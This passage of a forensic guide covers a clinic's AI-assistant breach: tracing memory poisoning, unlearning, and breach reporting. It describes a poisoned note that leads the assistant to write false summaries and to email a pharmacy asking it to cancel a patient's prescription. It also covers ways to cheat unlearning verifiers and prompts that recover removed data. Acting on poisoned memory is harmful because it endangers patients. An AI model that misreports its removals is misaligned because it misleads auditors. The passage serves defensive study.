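| Sessions | What the assistant did | What the investigator does |
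|---|---|---|
| 9 | Answered a question and saved nothing | Checks who got the answer and whether they acted on it |
| 1 | Answered the attacker | Adds the note to the list of texts the attacker may have read |
| 1 | Summarized the patient's profile as "Off lithium" | Has staff correct it |
| 1 | Wrote "Tremor. Stopped medication." in a summary for the next shift | Has staff correct it and warns those who read it |
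| 1 | Wrote a weekly summary of common side effects, with no patient details | Reads it and records that it reveals nothing about the patient |
| 1 | Emailed the pharmacy: "Please cancel this patient's next prescription" | Calls the pharmacy at once |

The first round finds three summaries and one email. If the log shows that the assistant read the summaries only in sessions where it also read the note, and wrote nothing else in those sessions, the second round adds nothing and the trace ends.

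The weekly summary shows why the investigator has to read each item. Ameur and colleagues treat everything in the prompt as a possible source, because leaving anything out could miss a hidden influence. This makes the list of possibly affected entries long. If an agent writes an entry from $f$ messages and a random share $p$ of all messages is compromised, the chance that the entry is listed is about $1-(1-p)^f$. In their tests, compromising 1% of messages put 73.0% of the derived entries on the list when the model read whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it read four messages at a time. The list is an upper limit on the affected entries, and reading them shows which ones carry the patient's information.

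Step 5 adds many more places to check. If the assistant stores data as OpenClaw does, the note and the three summaries each exist in a text file and in the database, for a total of eight copies. The database copies include embeddings that an attacker could invert. The original conversation and the 14 later sessions add 15 transcripts, and the sent email brings the total to 24 places, not counting backups.

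### Where the trail breaks without a record of reads

The table depends on step 2. Without a log of what the agent read, a transcript may still show a note that the agent fetched with a search tool, but it may not show one that the software added to the prompt automatically. The investigator then has to assume that any session after the note was created may have used it. If the clinic's assistant had run 600 sessions since then, the list would grow from 14 sessions to 600.

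Text searches can find some of the descendants. A search for "lithium" would find the profile but miss the summary for the next shift, which refers only to "medication". It would also miss the email to the pharmacy, which may be the most dangerous item and contains no wording that connects it to the note. In a test by Ameur and colleagues, a small model copied 14 of 35 planted secrets exactly into derived entries and mentioned the topic of 22. A search for the exact words would miss entries that kept only the topic.

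The investigator can narrow the 600 sessions to those about this patient, compare embeddings to find paraphrases, and rerun the memory searches on a preserved copy. The report should label what these methods find as likely descendants of the note. The methods also can't rule out that the attacker saw the note, because an answer can paraphrase it or use only part of it. Logs of memory reads are therefore useful even when every chat reply survives.

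### Why deleting the note leaves its descendants

Even if staff delete the note, the profile still contains "Off lithium". The assistant may read the profile in the next session and write the same false claim into a new note. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) argues that deletion has to cover the messages derived from the deleted one, or the content can reappear. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that deleting a memory usually changes one copy, while summaries and embeddings made from it survive. Cached answers and saved procedures can survive as well, according to *MEMOREPAIR* (2026).

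Ameur and colleagues measured the effect on ten long test conversations. After an ordinary deletion, an attacker who held all the files and current keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets that should have been erased. Encrypting each entry with its own key and destroying a deleted entry's key only reduced that to 67, because the agent had already copied most of the secrets into other entries.

Deleting the note early also removes the starting point of the trace, and may remove the ID that connects the note to the 14 sessions. The clinic should first block the assistant from reading the note and its summaries, but keep them until the investigator has finished. The summaries can then be repaired if their sources were recorded. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a program uses recorded sources to withdraw every summary based on a deleted record and rebuild it from the remaining records.

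Even a perfect repair of the clinic's systems doesn't correct information that has already left them. The pharmacy has its own copy of the request, and until someone corrects it, the patient may go without lithium because of a sentence that the clinic has deleted. The investigator should also check the assistant's other outgoing emails for patients' details, because *FORGETMENOT* measured a 31.9% leakage rate from Gemini's memory to an outside email recipient in a proof of concept.

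## Removing the data and testing whether it is gone

Deleting data from the clinic's systems doesn't affect the intruder's copies. It guards against the next leak, because a second intruder can't copy data the clinic no longer holds and the assistant can't repeat it. Patients may also have a right to erasure in certain circumstances under Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) notes that the article doesn't define how to test a trained model for what remains.

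The evidence copies made on the first day also contain the records. The clinic needs the copies until the investigation ends, so it should keep them locked and separate from every live system and set a date for deleting them.

### What a thief can learn from a removal

Suppose patients ask the clinic to remove 1,000 of the 10,000 training messages from the model, and the clinic trains a new adapter on the other 9,000. The intruder already has the old adapter. Anyone who can use both adapters can look for text that is probable under the old one but not the new one, and most of that text will come from the 1,000 removed messages.

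In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) built an attack that uses this difference. At each token, the attack exaggerates the difference between the two models, as Brzozowski and colleagues did with a fine-tuned model and its base. It skips tokens to which the old model gives a very low probability. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on synthetic patient notes, then trained a second model without some of them. The old model alone completed 14% of the removed notes word for word, and the attack, using both models, completed 21%.

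The comparison can also show which patients asked for removal. Gulati and Wunder measured how much the loss on each record rose between the old model and the retrained one. The rise was almost always larger for removed records than for kept ones (AUC above 0.99). But they project that if only one record in 100 had been removed, 37% to 79% of the records flagged by their two best methods would be removed ones.

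Wu and colleagues found no good defence. Mixing in unrelated training text barely weakened the attack, and adding enough random noise to block it also ruined the model. The clinic should therefore guard the new adapter more closely than it guarded the old one, and keep token probabilities out of the assistant's replies. If the clinic stops fine-tuning, the intruder has no new adapter to compare with the old one.

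### Rebuilding the index and the memory

A delete command may mark data as deleted without removing it, so the clinic should build a new index from the messages it is keeping, switch the assistant to it, and delete the old index with its snapshots and backups.

The investigator then checks the files on disk, because the database's API may hide leftover data. File size is a quick first test. The 40,000 live vectors take up about 246 MB, so 264 MB of vector data would suggest that someone copied the old index, including its 3,000 soft-deleted messages, instead of rebuilding it.

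A more exact test is to search an image of the disk for the removed vectors. The investigator can get their bytes from the evidence copy, and the first 32 bytes are enough to identify a vector. The search should include unused space, since deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk until something overwrites them. It should also cover rounded copies of the vectors. Compressed files can hide a match, so the investigator should first run the search on the old index, where it should find every removed vector.

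The clinic deletes or rebuilds every item in the assistant's memory that the trace links to a removed note. Then a tester asks the assistant about the patient in a new session and reads what it retrieved, because the assistant could refuse to answer while the note is still in its memory.

### Four ways to deal with the weights

The adapter contains no separate record to delete, and the clinic's options differ in how much assurance they give.

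| Option, strongest first | Cost | Reason to believe the data is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the adapter | The assistant loses the clinic's style | The base model never trained on the messages |
| Retrain from the base model without the records | One training run | The new adapter never trained on them |
| Retrain only the part that used them | Planning before the first training, and several models to store and run | The other parts never trained on them |
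| Approximate unlearning | Minutes of computing and often some quality | Test results alone |

To discard the adapter completely, the clinic must also delete the adapter's checkpoints and any copy of the base model with the adapter merged in. Models trained on replies written with the adapter may carry some of the same text, so the clinic should look for those too.

Retraining a small adapter takes little computing time. In *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), training a model with LoRA took about 20 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, while approximate unlearning took about 20 minutes on two. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports 8 to 30 minutes for each removal by approximate methods. At this scale, approximate unlearning saves little or no computing time, and it gives the least assurance that the data is gone. The new run has to start from the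 base model, because the old adapter was trained on the removed messages. The training list must also exclude copies, such as a nurse's reply that quotes the lithium message.

The third option began with *Machine Unlearning* (2019), which introduced the SISA method. The training program divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between the models. All the models answer each question, and the software combines their answers. The training program also feeds in each shard one slice at a time and saves the model before each new slice. To remove a record, it can restart training from the last save made before that record was added.

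With ten shards of 1,000 clinic messages, removing one message means retraining on at most 1,000. The saving disappears quickly as requests add up. If $k$ removed messages fall at random among $S$ shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}\right].$$

If records are spread at random across ten shards, removing five of them means retraining about 4 shards on average, and removing 20 means retraining nearly 9. Keeping all of a patient's messages in the same shard reduces the number that must be retrained.

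*DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes SISA as impractical for large language models because it needs too much computing and memory. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) presents a lighter version that uses adapters, training different LoRA layers on different slices of data in sequence. To remove a record, the owner switches off the layers that trained on its slice and on later slices. This removes the record immediately and exactly, but the model also loses what it learned from the later slices. Neither design can help the clinic with its present adapter, which was trained on all 10,000 messages together, and saving extra models would also leave more to steal in another breach.

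Approximate unlearning changes the existing model. The usual methods train it further with two aims, to raise the loss on the removed records and keep it low on the rest:

$$\min_\theta\; -L_\theta(\text{removed})+\alpha\,L_\theta(\text{kept}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance. Pushing the loss up in this way is called gradient ascent, and it can wreck the model if it goes too far. A variant called negative preference optimization limits the push. Another, SCRUB, trains a copy to agree with the old model on the kept records and disagree with it on the removed ones.

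### The standard for a successful removal

A removal succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable from one that never trained on the data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the distance from that standard as

$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|\text{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i)-\text{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i)\big\|^2.$$

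The distance between the unlearned model $\theta_u$ and a retrained model $\theta_r$ is the average squared gap between their predictions on $m$ test inputs. Removal meets the standard if this distance stays below a small tolerance. Since two retraining runs with different random seeds also differ, a fair test compares the unlearned model with several retrained ones.

Yu and colleagues argue that some methods can't reliably meet this standard. They trained models on the same four datasets in different orders, then used the same unlearning procedure to remove one dataset, working only from the data to be removed. The damage to accuracy on math problems varied by more than 20% depending on the training order. Removal was usually slowest when the unwanted data had come last. In one 8-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent lowered the log probability of the unwanted responses by 14.9 when that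 data came first and by 2.9 when it came last.

The clinic's messages came last, so they may be hard to remove this way. The argument doesn't cover methods that also train on the kept records, which the clinic still has.

### Why the final weights cannot prove a removal

An auditor might ask a supplier for the final weights and a log of every training step, then check that the removed messages appear nowhere in the log. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this check isn't enough, because different training data can produce the same weights.

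The reason is that training averages the changes from a batch of records at each step. Suppose the lithium message would raise one weight by 4 and the other message in its batch would raise it by 2, so the program raises it by 3. A batch of two other messages that would each raise it by 3 produces the same step. In a real model the match has to hold for all the weights at once, which is much harder, but larger batches make it easier because their averages vary less.

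Thudi and colleagues tried many random batches and kept the one whose training step came closest to the real one. On a small image classifier with batches of 1,000, the forged step landed about 0.000001 away from the real step. Without changing the model, a dishonest supplier could do this for every step that used a removed record and hand over a plausible log that leaves the record out, even though the real log for the same weights includes it.

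Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so an auditor needs evidence that the supplier carried out a suitable one. This evidence matters most when one party has to trust another. A clinic that retrains its own adapter has no reason to forge the log, but a regulator may still want to see how the training was done.

### Cheating a verifier

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of checking an unlearning procedure in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*. In one, the verifier repeats the logged training steps. In the other, the data's owner plants marked records that teach the model a telltale response during training, then asks for their removal and checks whether the response is gone.

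The researchers invented two ways to cheat. Lookalike retraining trains a new model without the removed records but replaces them with the most similar remaining records. An edited log reuses the original training log with small changes, so it needs far less computing. The table shows the results on one set of images, where a higher F1 score means the model classifies the removed images more accurately.

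| Model | Repeating the logged steps | Planted-record test | F1 on removed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | Not applicable | Detects the data | 100 |
| Honest retraining | Passes | Passes | 83.6 |
| Lookalike retraining | Passes with no error | Passes | 82.4 to 83.8 |
| Edited log | Passes if the verifier tolerates errors of about 0.001 | Detects the data | 100 |

The paper's title overstates these results. The model with the edited log clearly kept the removed images, but the planted records exposed this. Lookalike retraining passed both checks, but the resulting model did no better on the removed images than an honestly retrained one, so by this measure it had kept little of them. All the experiments used image classifiers.

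Later work has also made edited logs look less threatening. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the errors left by forged steps are often several orders of magnitude larger than the differences from repeating an honest computation, so a strict verifier would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves an upper bound on how much data could forge a given step, and the bound shrinks rapidly as the tolerance gets stricter.

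Neither reply deals with lookalike retraining, where every step is genuine and the error is zero. A verifier could prevent it by choosing the random seed that determines which records go into each batch.

A supplier can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to training and unlearning and aims to resist forgery. *ZK-APEX* (2025) warns that earlier proofs of full retraining are impractical to generate and let a supplier pick convenient batches. For a small adapter, an auditor can instead run the training on the clinic's machine, with a hashed list of messages and the auditor's own seed.

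Checks that look only at a model's answers are easier to pass without real unlearning, and *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents two attacks that do so. A proposal by Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (2026) would be risky in a breach. They tested eleven unlearning methods, and none managed to forget the data while also keeping the model useful, resisting membership tests and giving the supplier evidence of the removal.

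Their remedy trains the model to produce that evidence, a large drop in the probability of the removed text. It then drafts each reply with the original model and rejects drafts that would reveal removed content. The replies improve, but the server still holds the original model, whose weights contain the removed records. An intruder who copied the server's files, as the clinic's intruder did, would get the records the supplier had promised to remove.

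### Tests that bring removed text back

An unlearned model may have learned only to avoid certain answers, so a good test tries to undo the removal.

Organizations often compress a model by rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits each, which saves memory. Approximate unlearning usually changes the weights very little, and rounding can cancel the change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and the compressed format stores only tenths, both values become 0.3. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after compression to 4 bits.

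In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) ran a similar test on LoRA adapters with 400 questions about invented authors. After gradient ascent, the model's accuracy on the removed questions was 2.8%, but it rose to 26.2% when they rounded the adapter to 4 bits. With another method, it rose from 0.8% to 15.1%. Accuracy did not recover this way when they merged the adapter into the base model before compressing to 4 bits, so the test has to run the model the way the clinic does.

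The paper also calls 8-bit compression harmless, because accuracy on the removed questions was zero in every 8-bit test. But that included methods that had removed nothing and scored around 60% at full precision. The simulated rounding may have disabled the adapter, so the clinic should run its own 8-bit test.

Some removal methods hold up better under compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its removals largely survived both 8-bit and 4-bit compression, with some loss of quality. Khan and Sohel's own method also withstood compression, but accuracy on the questions the model should still have been able to answer was about 4.5%, compared with around 52% with ordinary gradient ascent.

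**Further training.** A short burst of training on harmless text can restore removed knowledge. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), 100 steps on ordinary web text were usually enough to restore performance completely. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) retrained models on other facts and then measured a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

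It was above 88% for facts that the models had learned in their original training. Messages from a short fine-tuning run may behave differently.

Training a model on harmless text can bring back data it was made to forget, and Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the form of that text matters more than its subject. They made a model forget ten invented authors, then trained it either on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, or on questions asking for different authors' full names in the same wording as the removed questions. When the model had been made to forget with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors brought back none of the forgotten names, while the questions with the same wording restored some within a few updates. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, Latin filler text restored forgotten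 answers about as well as text about the books did.

The clinic's next routine update could bring back a removed message without any attacker, because next month's patient messages will have much the same form as the removed ones. ReGap, which trains a model on its own guesses, gained almost nothing on unlearned models, but that earlier finding doesn't rule this out. Yoon and colleagues also found that recovery can peak partway through the extra training, so a tester should measure it after every step and keep the highest value. Rewriting the removed texts in many different forms before unlearning made recovery much harder.

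**Rephrased prompts.** A model that no longer answers one question may answer another about the same fact. *Cascade* (2026) tests each model on 400 removed facts, with 11 prompts per fact. It uses the first five kinds of prompt in the table, and the examples apply them to the lithium message.

| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | "My hands have been shaking since the" |
| Paraphrase | "Ever since they changed my tablets, my hands" |
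| Indirect | "What do patients with tremor ask about?" |
| Clue | "The patient's dose of l... went up, and then" |
| Extraction | "Repeat the message from the patient whose hands shake" |
| Several steps of reasoning | "Which regular blood test does the patient with shaking hands need?" |

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), questions that needed several steps of reasoning often recovered more than direct ones, across five unlearning methods and on most of the models. *REBEL* (2026) evolves its prompts automatically and finds that standard scores can substantially underestimate what is recoverable. A fixed list of questions therefore gives only a minimum estimate of what can still be recovered.

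### When a score near chance means nothing

The usual evidence of removal is a membership test with an AUC near 0.5. Gulati and Wunder tested whether this evidence is reliable by fine-tuning two small models on 1,000 records, then retraining them from the start on 800 of them, so the other 200 were certainly absent.

On research abstracts, the test gave both retrained models an AUC of about 0.47, close to chance. On book passages it gave 0.12 and 0.26, as if the removal had failed. The comparison passages came from a different group of books, so the test was partly detecting the difference between the groups. Replacing them with unused passages from the same source moved one model's AUC from 0.257 to 0.523.

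A score near 0.5 can also come from a broken model. Gulati and Wunder tried seven strengths of a gradient-ascent method on the abstracts, and four had an average AUC near chance, but all four ruined the model. Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss, measures how badly a model predicts text, and it was at least 12 times higher on the records the model should have kept. None of the settings they tried for three approximate methods removed the records selectively while keeping the model useful. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the clinic's larger model might give different results.

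### A test plan for the clinic's adapter

A clinic that has the resources for this plan also has the resources to retrain, and should put the retrained adapter into service. The plan is still useful for checking an adapter that a supplier claims to have cleaned. It can also catch mistakes in the clinic's own retraining, such as loading the wrong file.

1. **Fix the list and the pass marks.** List the 1,000 removed messages and every copy or quotation of them. Set the pass marks before seeing any scores.
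2. **Train the references.** Train three adapters from the base model on the 9,000 kept messages, with different seeds. Train three more on all 10,000, to see how much the scores vary when nothing has been removed.
3. **Check the controls.** Choose 1,000 messages from the 30,000 outside the training set, matched to the removed ones by site, date and length. On the retrained references, the membership test should give an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. If it doesn't, the controls are wrong.
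4. **Check that the test works.** Run it on the preserved copy of the stolen adapter, which did train on the messages. At the published LoRA rate of 17.6%, it would flag about 176 of the 1,000 at a false-positive rate of 1%.
5. **Score the new adapter.** Record the AUC, the number of removed messages flagged at the same threshold, and how much the losses have changed.
6. **Try to bring the messages back.** Compress the adapter in every format the clinic might use, train it for 100 steps on new patient messages, and ask the rephrased questions. Do the same to the retrained references.

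The count of flagged messages in step 5 matters because the AUC can hide a partial failure. If 100 of the 1,000 removed messages still scored above every control and the other 900 scored at random, the AUC would be $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$, which is just within the pass mark. But the test would flag about 109 messages, compared with about 10 for a clean adapter.

For the change in losses, Gulati and Wunder use

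$$\text{shift}(P)=\frac{L_{\text{new}}(P)-L_{\text{old}}(P)}{L_{\text{ref}}(\text{removed})-L_{\text{old}}(\text{removed})},$$

where $P$ is either the removed or the kept messages and "ref" is a retrained reference. Suppose the average loss on the removed messages is 2.1 with the old adapter, 2.6 with the reference and 2.5 with the new adapter. The shift is $0.4/0.5=0.8$. If the loss on the kept messages rose by 0.05, their shift is 0.1.

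Their criteria require a shift of at least 0.5 on the removed records, a shift of at most 0.2 in either direction on the kept ones, and a rise in perplexity of no more than 10%. Each adapter has to meet every criterion on its own, since a good average can hide several adapters that fail. In their tests, a routine update that removed nothing produced a shift of up to 0.13 on the records marked for removal, so a small shift isn't evidence of deletion.

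Because some details are easy to guess, recovery in step 6 counts against the new adapter only if it exceeds recovery from the references under the same treatment.

| What the clinic has established | What it can say |
|---|---|
| It has deleted the adapter and its copies, and the base model's hash matches the original | "No model we run has trained on these messages" |
| An auditor trained the new adapter from the base model, with the list and seed on record | "The new adapter did not train on these messages" |
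| An approximately cleaned adapter passed every step | "Our tests could not tell it from adapters that never trained on these messages", with the tests and their detection rates |
| An approximately cleaned adapter passed only the membership test | "One test could not pick out these messages" |
| The membership test also found nothing in the stolen adapter | Nothing about removal, because the test doesn't work |

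After an approximate removal, the clinic has to repeat the revival tests whenever it compresses the adapter in a new way or trains it further.

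## Reporting what could have been extracted

The clinic now has to tell other people what the intruder got, although much of its evidence consists of rates and probabilities. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that a forensic report needs a method and custody records that can survive a challenge, reasoning that a non-specialist can follow, and stated confidence that matches the evidence. It also has to meet legal deadlines. The field has no agreed vocabulary for uncertainty, so an investigator has to define the terms in the report.

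### Grading each claim

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of the fraudulent financial assistant, the firm grades each claim in its report as high, medium or low confidence, according to the access that supports it.

In a data theft, the grades can follow what the attacker ended up holding.

| Grade | When to use it | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| Taken | A log or a saved reply shows that the content reached the attacker | "Our assistant's saved replies show that it gave the attacker the contents of this note on [date]" |
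| Recoverable | A test rebuilt or confirmed the content from what the attacker holds | "Using [method] on [date], we reconstructed [number] of [number] messages chosen at random" |
| Exposed, not recovered in testing | The attacker could have reached the record, but no test recovered it | "The attacker could have copied this message. Our tests did not reconstruct it. A better method might" |

A file and the records used to make it can have different grades. The download log proves that the attacker took the adapter, but not that the attacker can read any of the 10,000 messages used to train it.

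A statement that data was recoverable must also give the error margin and what the attacker must already have, such as the text to check or the right prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat membership inference and similar techniques as indicators, not automatic proof of a cause, so a flag on one patient's message isn't enough to list that message as taken.

### The clinic's findings

Suppose the clinic's tests came out as in the earlier examples, with inversion recovering 120 of 400 sampled messages, or 30%. Applying that rate to all 43,000 messages would give 12,900, but the traffic doesn't support this figure. The test used vectors at 4 bytes per number, and only about 10,750 of those fit in the 66 MB that left the server. The number of vectors and the recovery rate both depend on $b$, the bytes per number:

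$$R(b)=\min\!\left(43{,}000,\ \frac{V}{d\,b}\right)\times\hat p(b),$$

where $V$ is the traffic, $d$ is the 1,536 numbers in each vector and $\hat p(b)$ is the recovery rate measured at that precision. Suppose the same test on vectors rounded to one byte recovered 80 of the 400, or 20%. The attacker could then recover about 3,200 messages from 4-byte copies and about 8,600 from one-byte copies. The clinic should report 8,600, with a sampling range of 6,900 to 10,300.

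The intruder could have avoided this limit by running the inversion on the server and sending out only the text, about 4 MB for the whole index. The investigator should search the disk image for an inverter or its output, and state in the report whether they found either.

Suppose the log shows that the agent's memory notes on 60 patients entered prompts in the attacker's sessions, and the saved replies disclose the contents of 25 of them, including the note on lithium.

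| Store | Taken | Recoverable | Exposed, not recovered in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector index, 43,000 messages | 66 MB of unknown content, so no message that the clinic can name | About 8,600 messages word for word, by inverting one-byte vectors | About 34,400 messages |
| Adapter, trained on 10,000 of those messages | The adapter file | 30 of 2,000 phone numbers, within 100,000 tries each from the right prompt. Someone who already has the texts could confirm 1,760 messages, at a 1% false-positive rate | The other 1,970 phone numbers, and 8,240 messages that the membership test missed |
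| Agent memory, notes on 1,200 patients | Notes on 25 patients | None beyond those 25 | Notes on 35 patients that entered a prompt but not a reply, and on 1,140 that the log never shows in the attacker's sessions |

The rows overlap, so the clinic can't add them up. The figures for the index and the adapter can rise as attack methods improve. The memory figures won't, because the attacker has only the replies, but they could change if the investigator finds another account the attacker used or a tool that received notes outside the chat.

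If the original texts survive, the clinic should try to invert every vector before writing to individual patients, because testing only a sample can't show whose messages the attacker could rebuild. If the test fails to reconstruct a message, the clinic still shouldn't tell the patient that the message is safe.

A letter to a patient needs the same facts in plainer words. The clinic might write, "An intruder may have copied a coded version of a message you sent us. In our tests, we turned about one in five of these coded messages back into readable words." The patient who takes lithium needs a different letter, because the attacker saw a note with a false statement in it: "The intruder read a note in which our assistant wrongly wrote that you have stopped taking lithium."

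### An overclaim and an underclaim

A worried manager might write:

> The attacker read 43,000 patient messages and a further 10,000 in our AI model.

No evidence shows that the attacker read any of the messages in the index, and the 10,000 are among the 43,000. A corrected version would be:

> The attacker could have copied coded versions of 43,000 patient messages. Our tests suggest that current methods could recover the exact words of about 8,600 of them. The attacker also downloaded an AI model that we had trained on 10,000 of the same messages.

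A company lawyer might prefer this:

> The attacker obtained only numerical data and a model file. We have no evidence that anyone accessed patient information.

Each sentence is misleading. The numbers encode patient messages, and the flow logs could not have shown which of them left the server. The saved replies also contain notes on patients. The correction has to include what the tests found:

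> The attacker obtained notes about 25 patients from our assistant. The attacker also downloaded a model from which we could extract 30 patients' phone numbers, and may have copied data from which about 8,600 messages could be reconstructed.

### Who the clinic must tell, and when

The GDPR applies if the clinic operates in the European Union, and the breach notification rule under HIPAA, the federal law on health information, applies if it operates in the United States.

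| Rule | Whom the clinic tells | When the duty applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The data protection authority | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The people affected | The breach is likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
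| HIPAA | The people affected | Impermissible access to unsecured health information, unless an assessment shows a low probability that the information was compromised | Without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovery |
| HIPAA | The Department of Health and Human Services | The same | With the patients' notices if 500 or more people are affected, otherwise within 60 days of the end of the calendar year |
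| HIPAA | Prominent local media | The breach affects more than 500 residents of one state | The same 60 days |

Article 33's 72-hour deadline is too short for most of the tests in this investigation. Elaasar and Lopes took about 62 hours to train an inverter for one embedding model. The article lets an organization supply information in phases, so the clinic can first report the number of exposed records, which it can count using only permissions and logs. It can send the recovery rates when it has them. A late first notice has to include the reasons for the delay.

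Article 34 excuses an organization from telling people about a breach if it had made the data unintelligible to anyone without authorization, for example by encrypting it. The clinic can't rely on this for its vectors, because it turned one in five back into text in its own test. HIPAA has a similar exception for information that the organization has encrypted or destroyed to a federal standard, but an embedding meets neither condition.

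HIPAA presumes that impermissible access is a breach, and the clinic has to prove otherwise. Its assessment must consider at least four factors:

1. The kind of information and how easily someone could identify the patient from it.
2. Who obtained it.
3. Whether that person actually acquired or viewed it.
4. How far the clinic has reduced the risk.

The tests mainly help assess the first and third factors. The lithium message contains no name, so a thief who rebuilt it might not know who wrote it. A message with a phone number is much easier to trace to its author. A failed inversion is weak evidence of a low probability of compromise, because the attacker can try again with a better method.

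### The proposed change to the European deadline

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 33 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Organizations would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the authority, and would have to report only breaches likely to result in a high risk (LexBlog, 2025).

The EU had not adopted the change by mid-November 2026, so the 72-hour deadline still applied. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that this position also sets a 96-hour deadline and that existing duties have not changed. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

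The higher threshold would probably make little difference to the clinic, because the intruder obtained readable health notes. It could matter a lot in a breach where the thief took only an adapter and the tests recovered little. The organization now has to notify the authority unless a risk is unlikely, but under the proposed rule it might not have to notify anyone.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, is also preparing a standard notification form. It adopted a common template with predefined answers and held a public consultation on it until August 5, 2026. The clinic should attach its table of findings to any such form, because ticking "data copied" would not show whether an adapter or the messages used to train it were copied.

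### Whether a model contains personal data

Breach duties apply only to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The clinic's notes are clearly personal data, and its embeddings almost certainly are too, since each vector represents one patient's message and the clinic can look up whose it is. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data stripped of names is not always personal data for everyone, but it judged the duty to inform people from the position of the organization that collected the data. Although that case was not about a breach, its reasoning suggests that the clinic can't excuse itself by arguing that the thief may not know whose vectors they are.

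Data protection authorities disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg authority argued that large language models store none. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and turns them into abstract statistical relationships, and that no token or weight refers to a particular person. An output that matches a real person's data may be a coincidence, and the authority doubted that attacks on models were practical enough to change its conclusion. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people's rights of access and erasure apply to the system's inputs and outputs, not the weights. Training must still comply with data protection law.

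The EDPB reached a different position in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting that data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both "insignificant" (EDPB, 2024). Both assessments have to include all the means that the controller (the organization responsible for the data) or another person is reasonably likely to use. The controller has to demonstrate this with evidence, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. The assessment covers membership inference as well as extraction, according to PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models*.

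Much of the disagreement is about which attacks count as reasonably likely. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice excluded methods that the law prohibits or that would take disproportionate effort. This is a reasonable argument about a model that stays on its owner's servers but a poor one about a stolen adapter, because the thief has already broken the law and can sample 100,000 outputs in less than two minutes at 1,000 a second.

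### The rulings on memorized lyrics

Courts have considered a similar question in copyright cases. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that its models could reproduce. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that memorizing the lyrics in the model was itself a reproduction, as Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. The court also held that the exception for text and data mining did not cover this memorization.

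Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify specific data inside the model. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, prompts as simple as a request for a song's chorus made the model reproduce them, and the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The law firm CMS adds that the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters.

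This ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case could reach the EU's Court of Justice, according to MME (2026). The appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026, when the same Munich court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno, as *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported. The Suno ruling wasn't final either. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* contrasts the OpenAI ruling with a UK decision that rejected a claim by Getty Images over an image model's weights.

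In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 American case about books used to train Llama, the court relied on a measured limit. An expert using prompts designed to bring out memorized text could not get any model to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books, as quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The judge concluded that nobody could currently use Llama to read those books. The word "currently" is important because such a limit depends on the extraction method. The beam search by Cooper and colleagues, for example, later extracted close copies of 17.1% of a different book. An investigator who reports a limit should therefore name the method and the date.

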